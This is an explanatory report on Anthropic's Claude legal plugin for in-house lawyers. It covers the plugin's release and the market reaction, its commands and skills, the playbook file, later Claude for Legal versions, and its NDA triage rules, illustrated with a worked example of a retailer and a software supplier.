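# What Anthropic's February 2026 Claude legal tool does for in-house legal teams

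## What did Anthropic release, and for whom?

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, published a legal plugin on 30 January 2026. It is a free set of instruction files for lawyers who work inside companies. Anthropic uses "plugin" to mean a bundle of instructions and connections that fits Claude to one kind of job. This one covers a company's routine legal work: sorting confidentiality agreements, checking contracts against the company's own negotiating positions, looking up existing agreements with a supplier, preparing briefings and drafting standard replies. It runs in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, which can read and write files in folders the user shares with it.

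### In-house legal work and its vocabulary

An in-house legal team works only for the company that employs it, and most of its requests come from colleagues. A salesperson needs a confidentiality agreement signed before meeting a prospect. The purchasing department wants to know whether last year's contract with a supplier covers a new order. A former customer asks for a copy of the personal data the company holds about them, and the company has to answer within the legal deadline. Little of this work is legally difficult, but very similar requests arrive every week.

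Legal departments have few people to deal with it. The Association of Corporate Counsel and the recruiting firm Major, Lindsey & Africa surveyed 576 legal departments in 45 countries for their 2026 benchmarking report. Major, Lindsey & Africa's *Total Legal Spend by Company Revenue Hits Six-Year Low In 2026* (2026) reports that the median department had one lawyer for every 367 employees. The firm's *2026 ACC Law Department Benchmarking Report* (2026) gives the earlier figure as one for every 300. At the new ratio, a company of 1,100 people has three lawyers. Lawyers' pay takes up 77% of internal legal spending, which leaves little for software.

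Contracts make up a large part of in-house legal teams' work. In a survey by the Corporate Legal Operations Consortium, a trade body, and the consultancy Harbor, 53% of legal departments named contracts as a growing strain, according to Above the Law's *Corporate Legal Departments Are Done Subsidizing Biglaw's Business Model* (2026). The survey covered 135 companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Legal Departments Predict Regulatory, Cybersecurity Work to Rise* (2026), and recorded departments' opinions of their workload rather than measuring it. Much of the contract work is repetitive. Docusign's *Legal Contract AI*, written by a company that sells contract software, singles out NDAs and purchasing contracts as high-volume agreements that a team can standardize. In a promotional video description reproduced in Practice Source's *Anthropic PR Video*, Anthropic claims that legal teams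 lose days each week to routine tasks such as marking up contracts and reviewing marketing copy, but the description includes no measurement to support this.

Understanding the plugin's instructions requires some contract vocabulary, which one example can illustrate. Suppose a retailer wants to rent stock-control software for $10,000 a month.

Before talks begin, the supplier wants to share its plans for future versions, and the retailer wants to share its sales figures. Both sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep shared information confidential. An NDA normally has exceptions, called carve-outs. For example, the retailer does not have to keep a price secret if the supplier has already published it on its website.

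The main contract then has to settle who pays if something goes wrong. A liability cap limits how much one party can owe the other. With a cap of twelve months' fees, the supplier owes at most $120,000, even if a fault in its software costs the retailer $500,000 in lost sales. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a particular kind of event, often a claim by an outsider. If a rival software firm sues the retailer, alleging that the program contains stolen code, a supplier that has given an indemnity pays for the defence and any damages.

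Suppose the supplier's draft caps its liability at three months' fees. The retailer's lawyer responds with a redline, a visible edit that strikes out "three" and adds "twelve" beside it so that the supplier can see both the old wording and the new.

The lawyer knows to ask for twelve months' fees because the company has a playbook, its written negotiating positions. For each clause, a playbook gives the standard term, the range the company will accept, and the escalation triggers, which are facts that send the matter to a senior or outside lawyer. Anthropic's *Legal Productivity Plugin*, the plugin's README file, contains a sample playbook. Its standard position on liability is a cap of twelve months' fees for both parties. A cap of six to 24 months' fees is acceptable, and uncapped liability is an escalation trigger. For the retailer's software, the acceptable range is therefore $60,000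 to $240,000, and the supplier's offer of $30,000 falls below it. On indemnities, the sample's preferred position is that each side protects the other against intellectual-property claims and data breaches, and any one-way indemnity is an escalation trigger.

### The release and its dates

Anthropic first released Cowork, on 12 January 2026, as a research preview, an early version meant to show how people use it. At first, only Max plan subscribers with a Mac could use it. Cowork grew out of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which people had begun using for work unrelated to programming. The user picks a folder and sets a task, and Claude makes a plan and carries it out, creating and editing files. Anthropic extended access to the cheaper Pro plan on 16 January and to the Team and Enterprise plans for organizations on 23 January, according to its *Cowork* (2026).

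On Friday 30 January Anthropic added support for plugins to Cowork and published eleven of its own as open source, so anyone may read, copy and change them. One is for legal work, and the others cover functions such as sales, finance, marketing, customer support and biology research. Anthropic's announcement, *Customize Cowork with plugins*, describes the legal plugin in one line: "Review documents, flag risks, and track compliance". Anthropic said its own team had built and used all eleven. Its lawyers are in much the same position as the plugin's intended users. Legal Business' *'I absolutely rely on Claude'* quotes Mark Pike, the company's associate general counsel, describing "a nimble team" trying to keep up with very fast growth.

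Plugin support was a research preview open to all paying Claude users. The files are free, but running them in Cowork requires a paid subscription. For the first eleven days it also required a Mac, until Cowork reached Windows on 10 February.

Anthropic released the tool on Friday 30 January, but many accounts date it to February, most of them because their writers went by the day they came across the story. The trade press took it up on Monday 2 February, as Artificial Lawyer's *Claude Crash Impact on Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis is Irrational* (2026) recounts of its own coverage, and the stock market reacted on Tuesday 3 February. *AI and the legal profession*, a commentary by Kozaris, Campbell and Kumaragamage from the law firm Allens, dates the release to 2 February. *Anthropic's Claude Legal Plugin* (2026), a retrospective published one month later, dates it to 3 February.

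News reports from that week made it easy to get the release date wrong. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic unveils Claude legal plugin and causes market meltdown* mentioned the unveiling and the share falls of "today (3 February)" in the same sentence. Marchese (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* for Dow Jones, wrote that shares fell on Tuesday after Anthropic revealed the tool, but didn't say which day Anthropic revealed it. On 4 February, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) described abilities that Anthropic had rolled out "this week".

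LawSites has given two dates for the first plugin's release. *Anthropic's Legal Plugin for Claude Cowork May Be the Opening Salvo* (2026), published at the time, gave 30 January. *Anthropic Goes All In on Legal* (2026), published in May when Anthropic released the larger set of plugins known as Claude for Legal, dated it to "early February". Anthropic's *Release notes* don't settle the date. They have no entry for 30 January and first mention Cowork plugins under 24 February, when Anthropic opened a plugin marketplace for organizations.

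Anthropic nonetheless launched the tool in January. Reuters reported on 3 February that the launch was the previous Friday, and Goodman's Law Gazette article, *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*, gives the date as Friday 30 January.

The plugin became famous because of that Tuesday's stock selloff. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by nearly 18%, while RELX, which owns LexisNexis, fell by 14% and Wolters Kluwer by about 13%. Reuters reported these falls in *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) and said that some investors blamed Anthropic's plugins.

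### Five commands for four groups of lawyers

What had caused the alarm was, in the words of LawSites, "a rather simple plugin". Its first version has five commands, shortcuts that the user types to start a set workflow. Anthropic's *Legal*, the plugin's product page, and the README describe them as follows:

- `/review-contract` compares a contract with the playbook clause by clause, flags the clauses green, yellow or red, and suggests redlines.
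- `/triage-nda` sorts an incoming NDA into one of three groups: standard approval, review by a lawyer on specific points, or full review.
- `/vendor-check`, followed by a supplier's name, lists the agreements already in place with that supplier, their expiry dates and their main terms.
- `/brief` prepares a morning summary, a research note on a legal question, or a rapid briefing on a developing incident.
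- `/respond` drafts a reply to a common inquiry from the company's own templates.

A later listing of the plugin, also titled *Legal*, shows nine skills, which are instruction files that Claude loads when a task matches their description. Users can also call them by typing a shortcut.

Anthropic wrote the plugin for four groups of in-house legal staff. Commercial counsel negotiate contracts, manage suppliers and support deals. Product counsel review new products and write terms of service and privacy policies. Privacy and compliance lawyers follow data-protection rules, answer people who ask about their personal data, and check data processing agreements, the contracts under which one company handles personal data for another. Litigation support staff prepare case briefings and document reviews, and issue discovery holds, which are orders to employees to keep documents that may become evidence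 in a lawsuit.

The commands serve some of these groups better than others. Three of the five (`/review-contract`, `/triage-nda` and `/vendor-check`) deal with agreements, which commercial counsel handle every day. For privacy lawyers and litigation staff, `/respond` has ready-made categories for personal-data requests and discovery holds, and the first version also has a skill for privacy compliance. Product counsel, who work on matters such as terms of service and product launches, have no command of their own. They can ask for a research note with `/brief`, but none of the original commands or skills sets out how to review a product.

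The README's example of everyday use shows where Anthropic expected the tool to save time. A supplier emails a contract. The lawyer uploads it, types `/review-contract`, and explains that the company is the customer, the deal must close by the end of the quarter, and data protection and liability matter most. Claude returns the flagged clauses, with replacement wording for the yellow and red ones, and the lawyer shares the analysis with the colleagues working on the deal. Anthropic's product page says licensed attorneys should review all outputs.

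### Instructions for an existing model

The plugin consists of instructions and settings for Claude, the same general model that Anthropic's customers use for other work, and did not require a new AI model. Its README lists fourteen files: one that identifies the plugin, one with settings for its links to other programs, the README itself, five command files and six skill files. Claude does the reading and writing, following the files' instructions on what to look for in a contract and how to lay out the answer. Damien Behan, innovation and technology director at the law firm Brodies, told Goodman that the plugin is "effectively a set of prompts" which anyone could download and use with another company's model. Behan added that law firms already use similar prompts in other legal AI tools.

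Michael Kennedy, who heads legal technology research at the firm Addleshaw Goddard, similarly told Goodman that a lawyer could already have built such a tool with Claude Code, using the firm's own playbooks. He attributed the market's attention to the tool's polish and Anthropic's name. Kozaris and colleagues, who tried the plugin, called it a starter kit of ready-made workflows and found it well executed for such an early product.

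Because the files contain only instructions, the quality of the work depends heavily on the model that follows them. Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 5 February, six days after the plugin. A team can also open the files, read the criteria Claude is told to use to judge an NDA, and change any that do not suit the company.

The plugin contains no legal database either. Westlaw and LexisNexis draw on court decisions and other legal material that their owners have spent decades collecting and making searchable. Artificial Lawyer judged that the plugin's work, mostly plain contract review, has "very little in common" with such a library, and so called the sale of the data companies' shares irrational. The lack of a database affects users most in `/brief`. Its morning summary uses the team's own email, calendar and documents, if the team has connected them, but its research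 notes on points of law have no collection of judgments or statutes to draw on unless the company links Claude to one.

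## How is the tool built, installed and fitted to a company?

The legal plugin's command and skill files sit in two folders, a layout that Anthropic's plugins share, according to Claude World's *Anthropic knowledge work plugins overview*. Anthropic wrote these files in Markdown, plain text with simple marks for headings and lists. The files that identify the plugin and list its connectors are in JSON, a stricter format in which a missing comma can stop a program from reading the file.

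### Commands, skills and connectors

A command file lists the steps of one job, while a skill file holds the knowledge for a kind of work, such as what makes a liability clause risky. Each skill file opens with a short description that Claude matches against the task. On 19 February 2026, the description in Anthropic's *contract-review skill* covered supplier contracts, customer agreements and any other commercial agreement that needs checking against standard positions. A lawyer who asks Claude in ordinary words to check a supplier's contract should therefore get the same criteria as one who types `/review-contract`.

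The first version has six skills:

- `contract-review` covers comparing a contract with the playbook, grading the differences and wording redlines.
- `nda-triage` has the criteria for sorting NDAs and deciding who should see them.
- `canned-responses` covers reply templates and the situations in which a template is unsuitable.
- `compliance` deals with privacy law, data processing agreements and requests for personal data.
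- `legal-risk-assessment` has a scale for grading legal risks.
- `meeting-briefing` covers preparing for meetings and keeping track of the tasks that come out of them.

The commands `/review-contract`, `/triage-nda` and `/respond` each have a skill on the same subject. Compliance, risk assessment and meeting preparation each have a skill but no command, so the user depends on Claude to recognize those tasks.

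Anthropic set up five connectors in advance. Slack gives Claude access to the team's chat messages, Box and Egnyte to its stored documents, Atlassian to its task lists, and Microsoft 365 to its email, calendar and files. The README, *Legal Productivity Plugin*, suggests keeping playbooks, templates and earlier contracts in cloud storage. The instructions use a placeholder for each type of connected program, so a company can substitute a different product. A company could also add contract management software and e-signature services, but it had to set up those connections itself.

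The plugin also works without connectors, but some commands then have little information to use. If a lawyer runs `/vendor-check` with only Box connected, Claude can list the agreements filed there but can't find an amendment that a colleague agreed by email. According to the README, Claude notes such gaps and suggests checking by hand.

For the first five months, the Microsoft 365 connector could only search and read. On 7 July Anthropic added tools that let Claude draft and send email, change calendar entries and create files in a company's Microsoft storage. An administrator has to switch these tools on before anyone can use them.

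### One contract review from start to finish

In the first version, the instructions for reviewing a contract were in two files, the command file and the `contract-review` skill. Anthropic later merged them into one file, */review-contract*. The steps here follow that file as it stood in May 2026, using the earlier example of the retailer whose software supplier offers a liability cap of three months' fees.

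The retailer's lawyer types `/review-contract` and attaches the draft, pastes its text, or links to it in a connected program. Claude then asks which side the lawyer is on, when the contract has to be final, which points matter most, and whether there is any business background, such as the size of the deal. If the lawyer answers only some of these questions, Claude goes ahead and notes its assumptions.

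Next, Claude looks for the company's playbook and, once it is loaded, reads the entire contract before flagging anything, because one clause can change the effect of another. For instance, an unlimited indemnity on page four may matter less if a general liability cap on page nine also covers it. Claude then compares each clause with the company's position. The supplier's cap of three months' fees is below the playbook's minimum of six, so Claude marks it red, explains the risk, proposes new wording and recommends that a senior lawyer look at it.

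The lawyer gets back a report that opens with the parties, the retailer's side of the deal, the deadline and whether Claude used the company's playbook or general standards. The three to five main problems come next, followed by the clause-by-clause analysis, a suggested negotiation strategy and a list of next steps. Claude also recommends an approval route, such as standard approval or senior counsel, but only if the company has connected its contract management software.

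### The playbook file

Someone has to write the company's positions in a text file called `legal.local.md`, which is separate from the package. In Cowork, the file can go in any folder the user has shared with Claude. In Claude Code, which also runs the plugin, it belongs in a project's settings folder.

The README's sample playbook, which a team can copy and edit, has these contract positions:

| Clause | Standard position | Also acceptable | Escalation triggers |
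|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Cap of 12 months' fees for both parties | Cap of 6 to 24 months' fees | No cap; liability for indirect losses |
| Indemnities | Each party covers intellectual-property claims and data breaches | Cover for outsiders' claims only | One-way or uncapped indemnity |
| Intellectual property | Each party keeps what it already owned; customer owns its data | None given | Broad transfer of rights, or a claim to work that existed before the contract |
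| Personal data | Data processing agreement required, with notice of a breach within 72 hours | None given | No such agreement on offer; transfers abroad without safeguards |
| Length | One year, with a right to leave on 30 days' notice | Several years, with a right to leave after the first term | Automatic renewal without a notice period; no right to leave |
| Governing law | The company's own jurisdiction | New York, Delaware, California, or England and Wales | Unusual jurisdictions; compulsory arbitration in an unfavorable place |

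A company changes a position by editing a line of text. If the retailer decides never to accept a cap below nine months' fees, its lawyer replaces "6-24 months" with "9-24 months" and saves the file. Claude would then mark an offer of eight months for escalation, where before it would have treated the offer as negotiable. The sample also has short entries for NDAs and for the location of the team's reply templates.

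The sample has positions on only six kinds of clause, while the May version of the review instructions lists twelve that Claude should check at a minimum. The other six are confidentiality, warranties, insurance, transfer of the contract to another company, events outside the parties' control, and payment. Unless the team adds its own positions on these, Claude can compare those clauses only with general commercial standards, which won't reflect, for example, a finance department's rule that the company never pays in under 60 days.

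If Claude finds no playbook, it should say so and offer to help write one. In the May version, the user can either answer questions about the company's position on each main clause or go straight to a general review. Claude must label a general review as based on commercial standards. The report otherwise looks the same as one based on a playbook, with the same colors and suggested wording, so without the label a colleague outside the legal team could easily take a green flag to mean the company had approved the clause.

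Anthropic warns in the README that its default examples reflect US law and practice, specifically in Delaware, New York and California. Teams elsewhere must rewrite the playbook to fit their own legal requirements, usual contract terms and compliance duties before relying on the results. A Dutch company that only filled in the blank for its home jurisdiction would still have Delaware on its list of acceptable governing laws. Claude would then treat a Delaware clause as a point to negotiate, even if the company's lawyers would never agree to litigate there.

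### Plans, prices and company-wide distribution

Cowork requires a paid Claude plan. AIScroll's *Claude Cowork Lands on Windows*, a secondary source, listed February 2026 monthly prices per person of $17 to $20 for Pro, $100 or $200 for Max, and $100 to $125 for Team Premium. From 12 February, companies could also buy an Enterprise plan, which includes Cowork, on Anthropic's website without first talking to a salesperson.

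Some legal departments may pay nothing extra. Mark Allen, director of legal operations at the property company Zillow, told Bloomberg Government that many large companies already have an enterprise subscription to Claude or a competing model. He compared this with a company's Google or Microsoft software, which the legal department uses but doesn't pay for from its own technology budget.

The 10 February Windows version of Cowork had all the functions of the Mac version, including plugins and connectors, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic brings its AI agent software Claude Cowork to Windows*. Users install the plugin from a menu in Cowork. Anthropic's *Use plugins in Cowork* adds that administrators on Enterprise plans can restrict which plugins their staff install.

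Sharing the plugin across a team was harder at first. In its announcement of 30 January, Anthropic said that Cowork saved plugins on each user's machine and that better support for sharing would follow within weeks. Each lawyer on a team therefore had to install the plugin separately. If one of them edited a skill, the others would keep using the old version until someone sent them the new one. Their copies of a playbook could also come to differ unless the team kept it in a synchronized folder.

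On 24 February, Anthropic added a plugin marketplace and administrator controls for Team and Enterprise plans. Tarre (2026) reported in *Anthropic boosts Claude Cowork with new plugins, admin tools* that a company could now set up a private marketplace, distribute its own plugins there and control which staff had access. Anthropic's *Manage Cowork plugins for your organization* explains how to supply a marketplace with plugins from a code repository, an online store that keeps every version of a set of files. A legal department can keep its edited version of the plugin there and update everyone's copy from one place. The person who connects the repository is more likely to be an IT colleague than a lawyer.

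Cowork left its preview stage on 9 April. Enterprise administrators could then turn it on for particular teams and, according to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, set a budget for each. It became available in web browsers and on phones from 7 July, starting with Max subscribers. On 16 September Anthropic began giving Pro and Max users all of Cowork's features in any conversation with Claude, so they no longer have to choose a separate mode.

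### Whether a team needs technical help

Claude World says the plugins need "No code, no infrastructure, no build steps", which is accurate for the files themselves. Anthropic's guide to introducing Claude in legal organizations, *Claude for the legal industry* (2026), also describes simple skills as text with no code, although more advanced ones can include small programs.

Sheena Ferrari, who formerly led legal operations at Fitbit, Zendesk and Snap, was less convinced. She told Bloomberg Government in the week of the release that she would have to hire someone to implement the plugin fully, a hidden cost of a free tool. She thought legal departments still had to choose between building and buying, because with the plugin "you're doing it all yourself". She also said that specialist legal software companies offered more and better connections to other programs, which had cost millions of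 dollars to build.

Ferrari was talking about full implementation, which involves much more than editing a text file. One lawyer can install the plugin, copy the sample playbook, change a dozen lines and review a contract the same afternoon. A department also has to agree on its positions, write its reply templates, get permission to connect its email and document stores, and keep all of this up to date. Little of this work is programming, but it takes time that a three-person team may not have.

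Anthropic's advice supports her point about larger departments. Its guide recommends reviewing security and privilege, starting with two or three teams and one or two connected systems, and meeting weekly during the trial. The company also wrote in *Introducing artifacts for legal work with Claude* (2026) that simpler setup was among legal teams' most common requests after May. By then Anthropic had replaced the blank playbook file with a guided interview in its newer plugins, so fitting the tool to a company evidently remained an obstacle.

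### Later versions and Claude for Legal

Anthropic first reorganized the original plugin, whose commands and skills were still separate on 19 February. Version 1.2.0, in circulation in May, had only skills, nine in all. Anthropic had merged the contract, NDA and reply commands with the skills on the same subjects, which reduced eleven files to eight. `/respond` became `legal-response`. The ninth skill, `signature-request`, was new and prepares a finished contract for electronic signature. Anthropic also added ready-made connectors to Docusign, for use with the new skill, and to Gmail, Google Calendar and several project-tracking programs. Companies still had to connect contract management software themselves.

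The larger change came on 12 May, when Anthropic announced Claude for Legal in *Claude per il settore legale* (2026). It has twelve new plugins and more than twenty connectors. Nine of the plugins cover areas of practice: commercial, corporate, employment, privacy, product, regulatory, AI governance, intellectual property and litigation. The other three serve law students, legal clinics, and lawyers looking for skills that other people have published. The first version had no command for product counsel, but the new product plugin reviews product launches and checks marketing claims.

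Jason Winmill, who advises legal teams on technology, told Bloomberg Government that most in-house lawyers want this kind of focus on specific practice areas. Bob Ambrogi wrote on LawNext that the May release was considerably more substantial than the February plugin.

Each new plugin begins with a setup interview, which replaces the blank playbook file. According to Anthropic's *claude-for-legal*, the README for the new set, the interview takes 10 to 20 minutes per plugin, so a team installing the commercial, privacy and product plugins would need 30 to 60 minutes. People who want to start at once can use a two-minute version and add detail later. Anthropic warns that skipping the interview is the most common reason for generic results.

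In the commercial plugin's interview, Claude follows the instructions in Anthropic's *cold-start-interview* and asks for five to ten recently signed agreements and any written rules on who approves what. It works out the company's actual positions from the agreements and notes where they differ from what the lawyer has said. Suppose the retailer's lawyer says the company insists on a cap of twelve months' fees, but seven of its last ten contracts have a cap of six. A hand-written playbook would record only the twelve-month cap, whereas Claude would note the difference. The lawyer can then decide whether to change the stated position or enforce it.

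Claude writes the results into a practice profile, a plain-English file that all the plugin's other skills read. The lawyer can edit the file directly, and plugin updates don't overwrite it. The commercial plugin also has a scheduled task that compares the profile with later deals. If the company keeps departing from its playbook on a clause, the task proposes a change, which a lawyer can approve.

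The new connectors filled some of the gaps in the first version. They include links to Ironclad's contract management software, the document stores iManage and NetDocuments, and several collections of court decisions. The original plugin had no case database, but Claude can now look up cases for a research note if one of these collections is connected. Many of the connectors work only if the company already pays for the underlying service. For instance, the link to Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel Legal, which draws on Westlaw, requires a CoCounsel subscription.

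Claude for Legal also brought the work into the programs where lawyers edit documents. Anthropic had released a test version of Claude for Word in April, with contract review as its first example. By May, Claude worked inside Word, Outlook, Excel and PowerPoint and could carry a task between them. A lawyer could finish a redline in Word, for example, and have Claude draft the covering email in Outlook. In Word, the contract skills produce tracked changes, which the lawyer accepts or rejects one at a time. Under the first version's instructions, Claude instead put the suggested wording in the review report, next to a quotation of the original clause.

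Anthropic also published templates for hosted agents, versions of Claude that run on its servers and carry out a task on a schedule without anyone opening Claude. One checks for contracts approaching their renewal dates, and another monitors regulators' announcements. A legal department needs technical staff to set these agents up, because someone has to run scripts and connect them to the company's own systems. Anthropic's guide lists engineering teams as their main users.

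On 28 October Anthropic added six legal artifacts, its name for interactive tools such as trackers and dashboards that colleagues can share:

- Cite check compares a legal document with its sources and flags misquotations, wrong page numbers and sources that don't support the point.
- Jurisdiction survey matrix sets out how the law on one topic differs between states or countries.
- Matter board gathers open matters from letters, emails or spreadsheets and shows who is responsible for each and what is due next.
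- Playbook deviation board finds the clauses in a set of contracts that depart from the company's standard terms and sends each one to the person who approves exceptions.
- Regulatory horizon scan places coming regulations on a timeline and ranks them by their likely effect on the company.
- Tabular review extracts chosen terms from many contracts into one table, with links to the original wording.

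Each opens with a worked example, so a lawyer can see the finished result before connecting any data. The playbook deviation board applies the original plugin's main idea to a whole set of contracts instead of a single one. Anthropic said it had added more than 60 legal connectors since launching Claude for Legal, including one to Bloomberg Law.

The original plugin is still available. Anthropic listed it on its website on 10 November 2026, with a description that used the old command name `/respond`. The commercial plugin also handles contracts and NDAs, and adds a setup interview, renewal tracking and tracked changes in Word. A team that switches can reuse its `legal.local.md` file, because the setup interview accepts an existing playbook as a starting document.

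## How does it sort incoming confidentiality agreements?

Sorting NDAs is the plugin's simplest contract job. When a salesperson forwards a prospect's NDA, someone has to decide whether the company can sign it as is. Anthropic's *NDA Triage Skill* (2026), released with the plugin on 30 January, instructs Claude to label each NDA green, yellow or red. The merged version, Anthropic's *triage-nda* (2026), in circulation by 13 March, kept the same rules for the three colors.

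As in a contract review, Claude first looks for the company's positions in the playbook file. It then works through a ten-point checklist, assigns the agreement a color and recommends who should handle it next.

### The ten-point checklist

Suppose the stock-control supplier sends the retailer an NDA before the two companies exchange anything. The checklist in Anthropic's *NDA Triage Skill* starts with the type of agreement. In a mutual NDA both sides promise to protect what they receive, while in a unilateral one only the recipient makes that promise. The supplier wants to share its product plans and the retailer wants to share its sales figures, so they need a mutual NDA. Claude also checks that the NDA isn't a section of a larger contract.

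The second point is the definition of confidential information. A definition such as "all information of any kind" is too wide, because it would cover the supplier's published price list. Some NDAs protect only what the sender has marked as confidential. That works for documents, but a remark made in a meeting can't be marked, so Anthropic treats confirming it in writing within 30 days as normal.

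The recipient's duties come third. The retailer should take reasonable care of the supplier's plans, use them only for the stated purpose, and show them only to people who need them and have accepted similar duties. Claude should flag impractical demands, such as encrypting every message or keeping a physical log.

The fourth point is the carve-outs. Anthropic expects all five of these:

- Public knowledge: the supplier publishes its plans, so the retailer no longer has to keep them secret.
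- Prior possession: the retailer already had the information before the supplier shared it.
- Independent development: the retailer's own programmers design a similar feature without using the supplier's plans.
- Receipt from a third party: a consultant who is free to share the information gives it to the retailer.
- Legal compulsion: a court orders the retailer to hand over documents, and the retailer may comply after warning the supplier, if the law allows a warning.

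LexisNexis' *Confidentiality nondisclosure and secrecy agreements* lists the first four as the most common exclusions from the definition of confidential information. Legal compulsion is different because the information stays confidential. The retailer may give the supplier's plans to the court but still can't show them to anyone else. So Solanki and Richter, in *Confidentiality agreement drafting and template resources*, treat legal compulsion as an exception to the duty not to disclose. An NDA may put this exception in a separate clause, so Claude has to read past the list of exclusions before reporting it missing.

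The fifth point covers who the recipient may share the information with: employees, contractors and advisers, related companies if the project needs them, and authorities when the law requires it. Without permission to share it with advisers, the retailer couldn't show the supplier's plans to its outside IT consultant.

The sixth point is the length of the NDA's two periods. The term is the period in which the companies share information, and the survival period is how long they must keep it secret afterward. Anthropic's standard ranges are one to three years for the term and two to five for survival. If the retailer signs a two-year NDA with three years' survival in March 2026, the two sides can exchange information until March 2028 and must protect it until March 2031. Claude should flag a confidentiality duty with no end date unless it covers trade secrets, valuable information that the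 law protects for as long as it stays secret.

Contract data broadly support these ranges. Common Paper's *Contract Benchmark Report* draws on more than 1,000 companies that use its contract platform. Of the NDAs with a fixed term, 74% ran for one year, 15% for two and 5% for three. The most common confidentiality period was two years, in 56% of all the NDAs, but 26% had no limit. Under Anthropic's rules, an unlimited duty without a trade-secret reason is red, so up to 26% of these NDAs would need full legal review on this point alone. Common Paper's customers are largely software sellers using its standard form, so other industries may differ. Solanki and Richter give one to five years as the typical survival period, so an NDA with one year's survival can be ordinary and still fall outside Anthropic's green range.

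The seventh point covers what happens to the information when talks end. The retailer should have to return or destroy it, except for copies that the law or its backup systems require it to keep. Anthropic accepts a signed statement that the retailer has destroyed the rest, but considers a sworn affidavit too burdensome.

The eighth point is remedies. An NDA normally acknowledges that a court may order someone to stop a leak. Claude should flag a fixed penalty, such as $100,000 per disclosure regardless of the actual harm, and any remedy that only one side of a mutual NDA can use.

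The tenth point is governing law. Anthropic expects the agreement to use the law of an established commercial jurisdiction and the courts of the same or a related place. It also expects the agreement not to require arbitration, in which private arbitrators decide disputes instead of a court.

### Hidden restrictions and residuals clauses

The ninth point covers clauses that do more than protect secrets. A non-solicitation clause stops each company from recruiting the other's staff, and a non-compete stops a company from entering a competing business. An exclusivity clause would stop the retailer from talking to other software suppliers. A standstill, normally found in takeover talks, stops a potential buyer from bidding for a company or buying its shares for a time. Claude also looks for clauses that transfer or license intellectual property, and for audit rights, which would let the supplier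 inspect the retailer's records. A salesperson who thinks an NDA only protects secrets could easily miss any of these.

Anthropic says non-solicitation clauses belong in employment contracts, merger agreements or specific commercial deals, so Claude should propose deleting them from NDAs. If the other side insists, the fallback is a 12-month ban on targeted approaches, which leaves both companies free to advertise jobs generally. Solanki and Richter mention non-solicitation and standstill clauses as frequent additions to merger NDAs. Anthropic makes an exception for standstills in merger NDAs but not for non-solicitation, so Claude may rate an ordinary merger NDA red. This does little harm because a lawyer should be handling a merger anyway.

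Residuals clauses are also part of the ninth point and are harder to judge. They let people use what they happen to remember of the other side's confidential information. Common Paper's *Allow a potential investor to use residual information* gives the example of a startup employee who reads a customer's internal document, returns it, and later recalls some of it without having taken notes or tried to memorize it. A residuals clause in the NDA lets the employee use that information.

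The law firm Wyrick Robbins explains in *Nondisclosure agreements understanding the risks and benefits of a residuals clause* that recipients want residuals clauses because their staff can't unlearn what they picked up on a project. The firm also warns that a broad clause can undermine the entire NDA or destroy trade-secret protection.

Under Anthropic's checklist, a narrow residuals clause covers only what individuals retain in unaided memory, and excludes trade secrets and patented information. Referring to memory doesn't by itself make a clause narrow. A sample in Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *More About "Boilerplate" Non-disclosure Agreements* also refers to "unaided memory", but lets the recipient use remembered ideas and know-how for any purpose. Under that clause, the retailer could build its own version of a feature it remembered from the supplier's plans. Another law firm, Venable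 (2018), criticized a similar clause partly because it didn't limit the recipient to internal use. For companies that have to accept a residuals clause, Farrer & Co's *Remember remember residuals clauses in NDAs risks and how to manage them* recommends excluding notes and anything deliberately memorized.

### The three colors

The tool rates an NDA green only if it meets all ten of Anthropic's green conditions, which largely repeat the checklist. Any one item from the yellow or red list is enough to give the NDA that list's color.

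| Color | When it applies | What happens next | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Every carve-out is present, the periods are standard, there are no hidden restrictions, and the other conditions hold | The company approves and signs under its usual signing authority | Same day |
| Yellow | The NDA has a modest problem, such as a five-year term, a somewhat wide definition or one missing carve-out that is easy to add | A designated reviewer looks at the flagged points | 1 to 2 business days |
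| Red | The NDA has a serious problem, such as a missing critical carve-out, a non-solicitation clause, a fixed penalty or a term of ten years or more | Nobody signs; a lawyer reviews the whole document, and the company negotiates, offers its own form or declines | 3 to 5 business days |

The times are Anthropic's estimates, not measurements, of how long people take to handle each class. A three-lawyer team in a busy week may need longer.

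Claude's report lists the NDA's color rating, parties, type, term and governing law. In the merged version, Claude must also state whether it used the company's playbook or default standards. A table marks each check as pass, flag or fail. For each problem, Claude describes the clause, explains the risk and suggests a fix.

### One NDA, two versions

Suppose the supplier's NDA is mutual, with a two-year term and a three-year survival period. Its residuals clause covers only general ideas that staff remember without notes, excludes trade secrets and patentable inventions, and grants no license. The NDA has four of the five carve-outs but lacks the one for independent development. Everything else is standard.

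| Check | Supplier's draft | Result under Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Mutual | Meets the green condition |
| Term | Two years | Meets the green condition |
| Survival | Three years | Meets the green condition |
| Residuals | Narrow clause | Meets the green condition but is also on the yellow list |
| Carve-outs | No independent development | Fits both the yellow and the red list |

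This NDA lacks the carve-out for independent development, so it can't be green, which requires all the carve-outs. It could be yellow, because the yellow list includes one missing carve-out "that could be added without difficulty", and Anthropic's suggested fix is to add the standard wording. But red is the better reading, because the red list includes missing critical carve-outs, with independent development as an example, and yellow is only for NDAs that are not "fundamentally problematic".

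If the retailer's programmers later build a forecasting program, the supplier could claim that they took the idea from its product plans. Because of the omission, the retailer would have no carve-out to rely on, even if the programmers had never seen the plans.

A lawyer sees the NDA whether it is yellow or red, so the rating mainly affects how long the retailer waits. If the NDA arrives on Monday morning, the retailer can expect an answer on Tuesday or Wednesday with a yellow rating. With a red rating, it can expect one on Thursday at the earliest and possibly not until the following Monday, even though the NDA may need only one added sentence.

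Suppose the supplier adds a clause barring either company from recruiting the other's employees for 18 months. The NDA is now clearly red, because non-solicitation clauses are on the red list and the yellow list has no milder version of them. Claude should tell the retailer not to sign, and should propose deleting the clause and adding the missing carve-out. If the retailer has a standard NDA, Claude should recommend sending that back instead.

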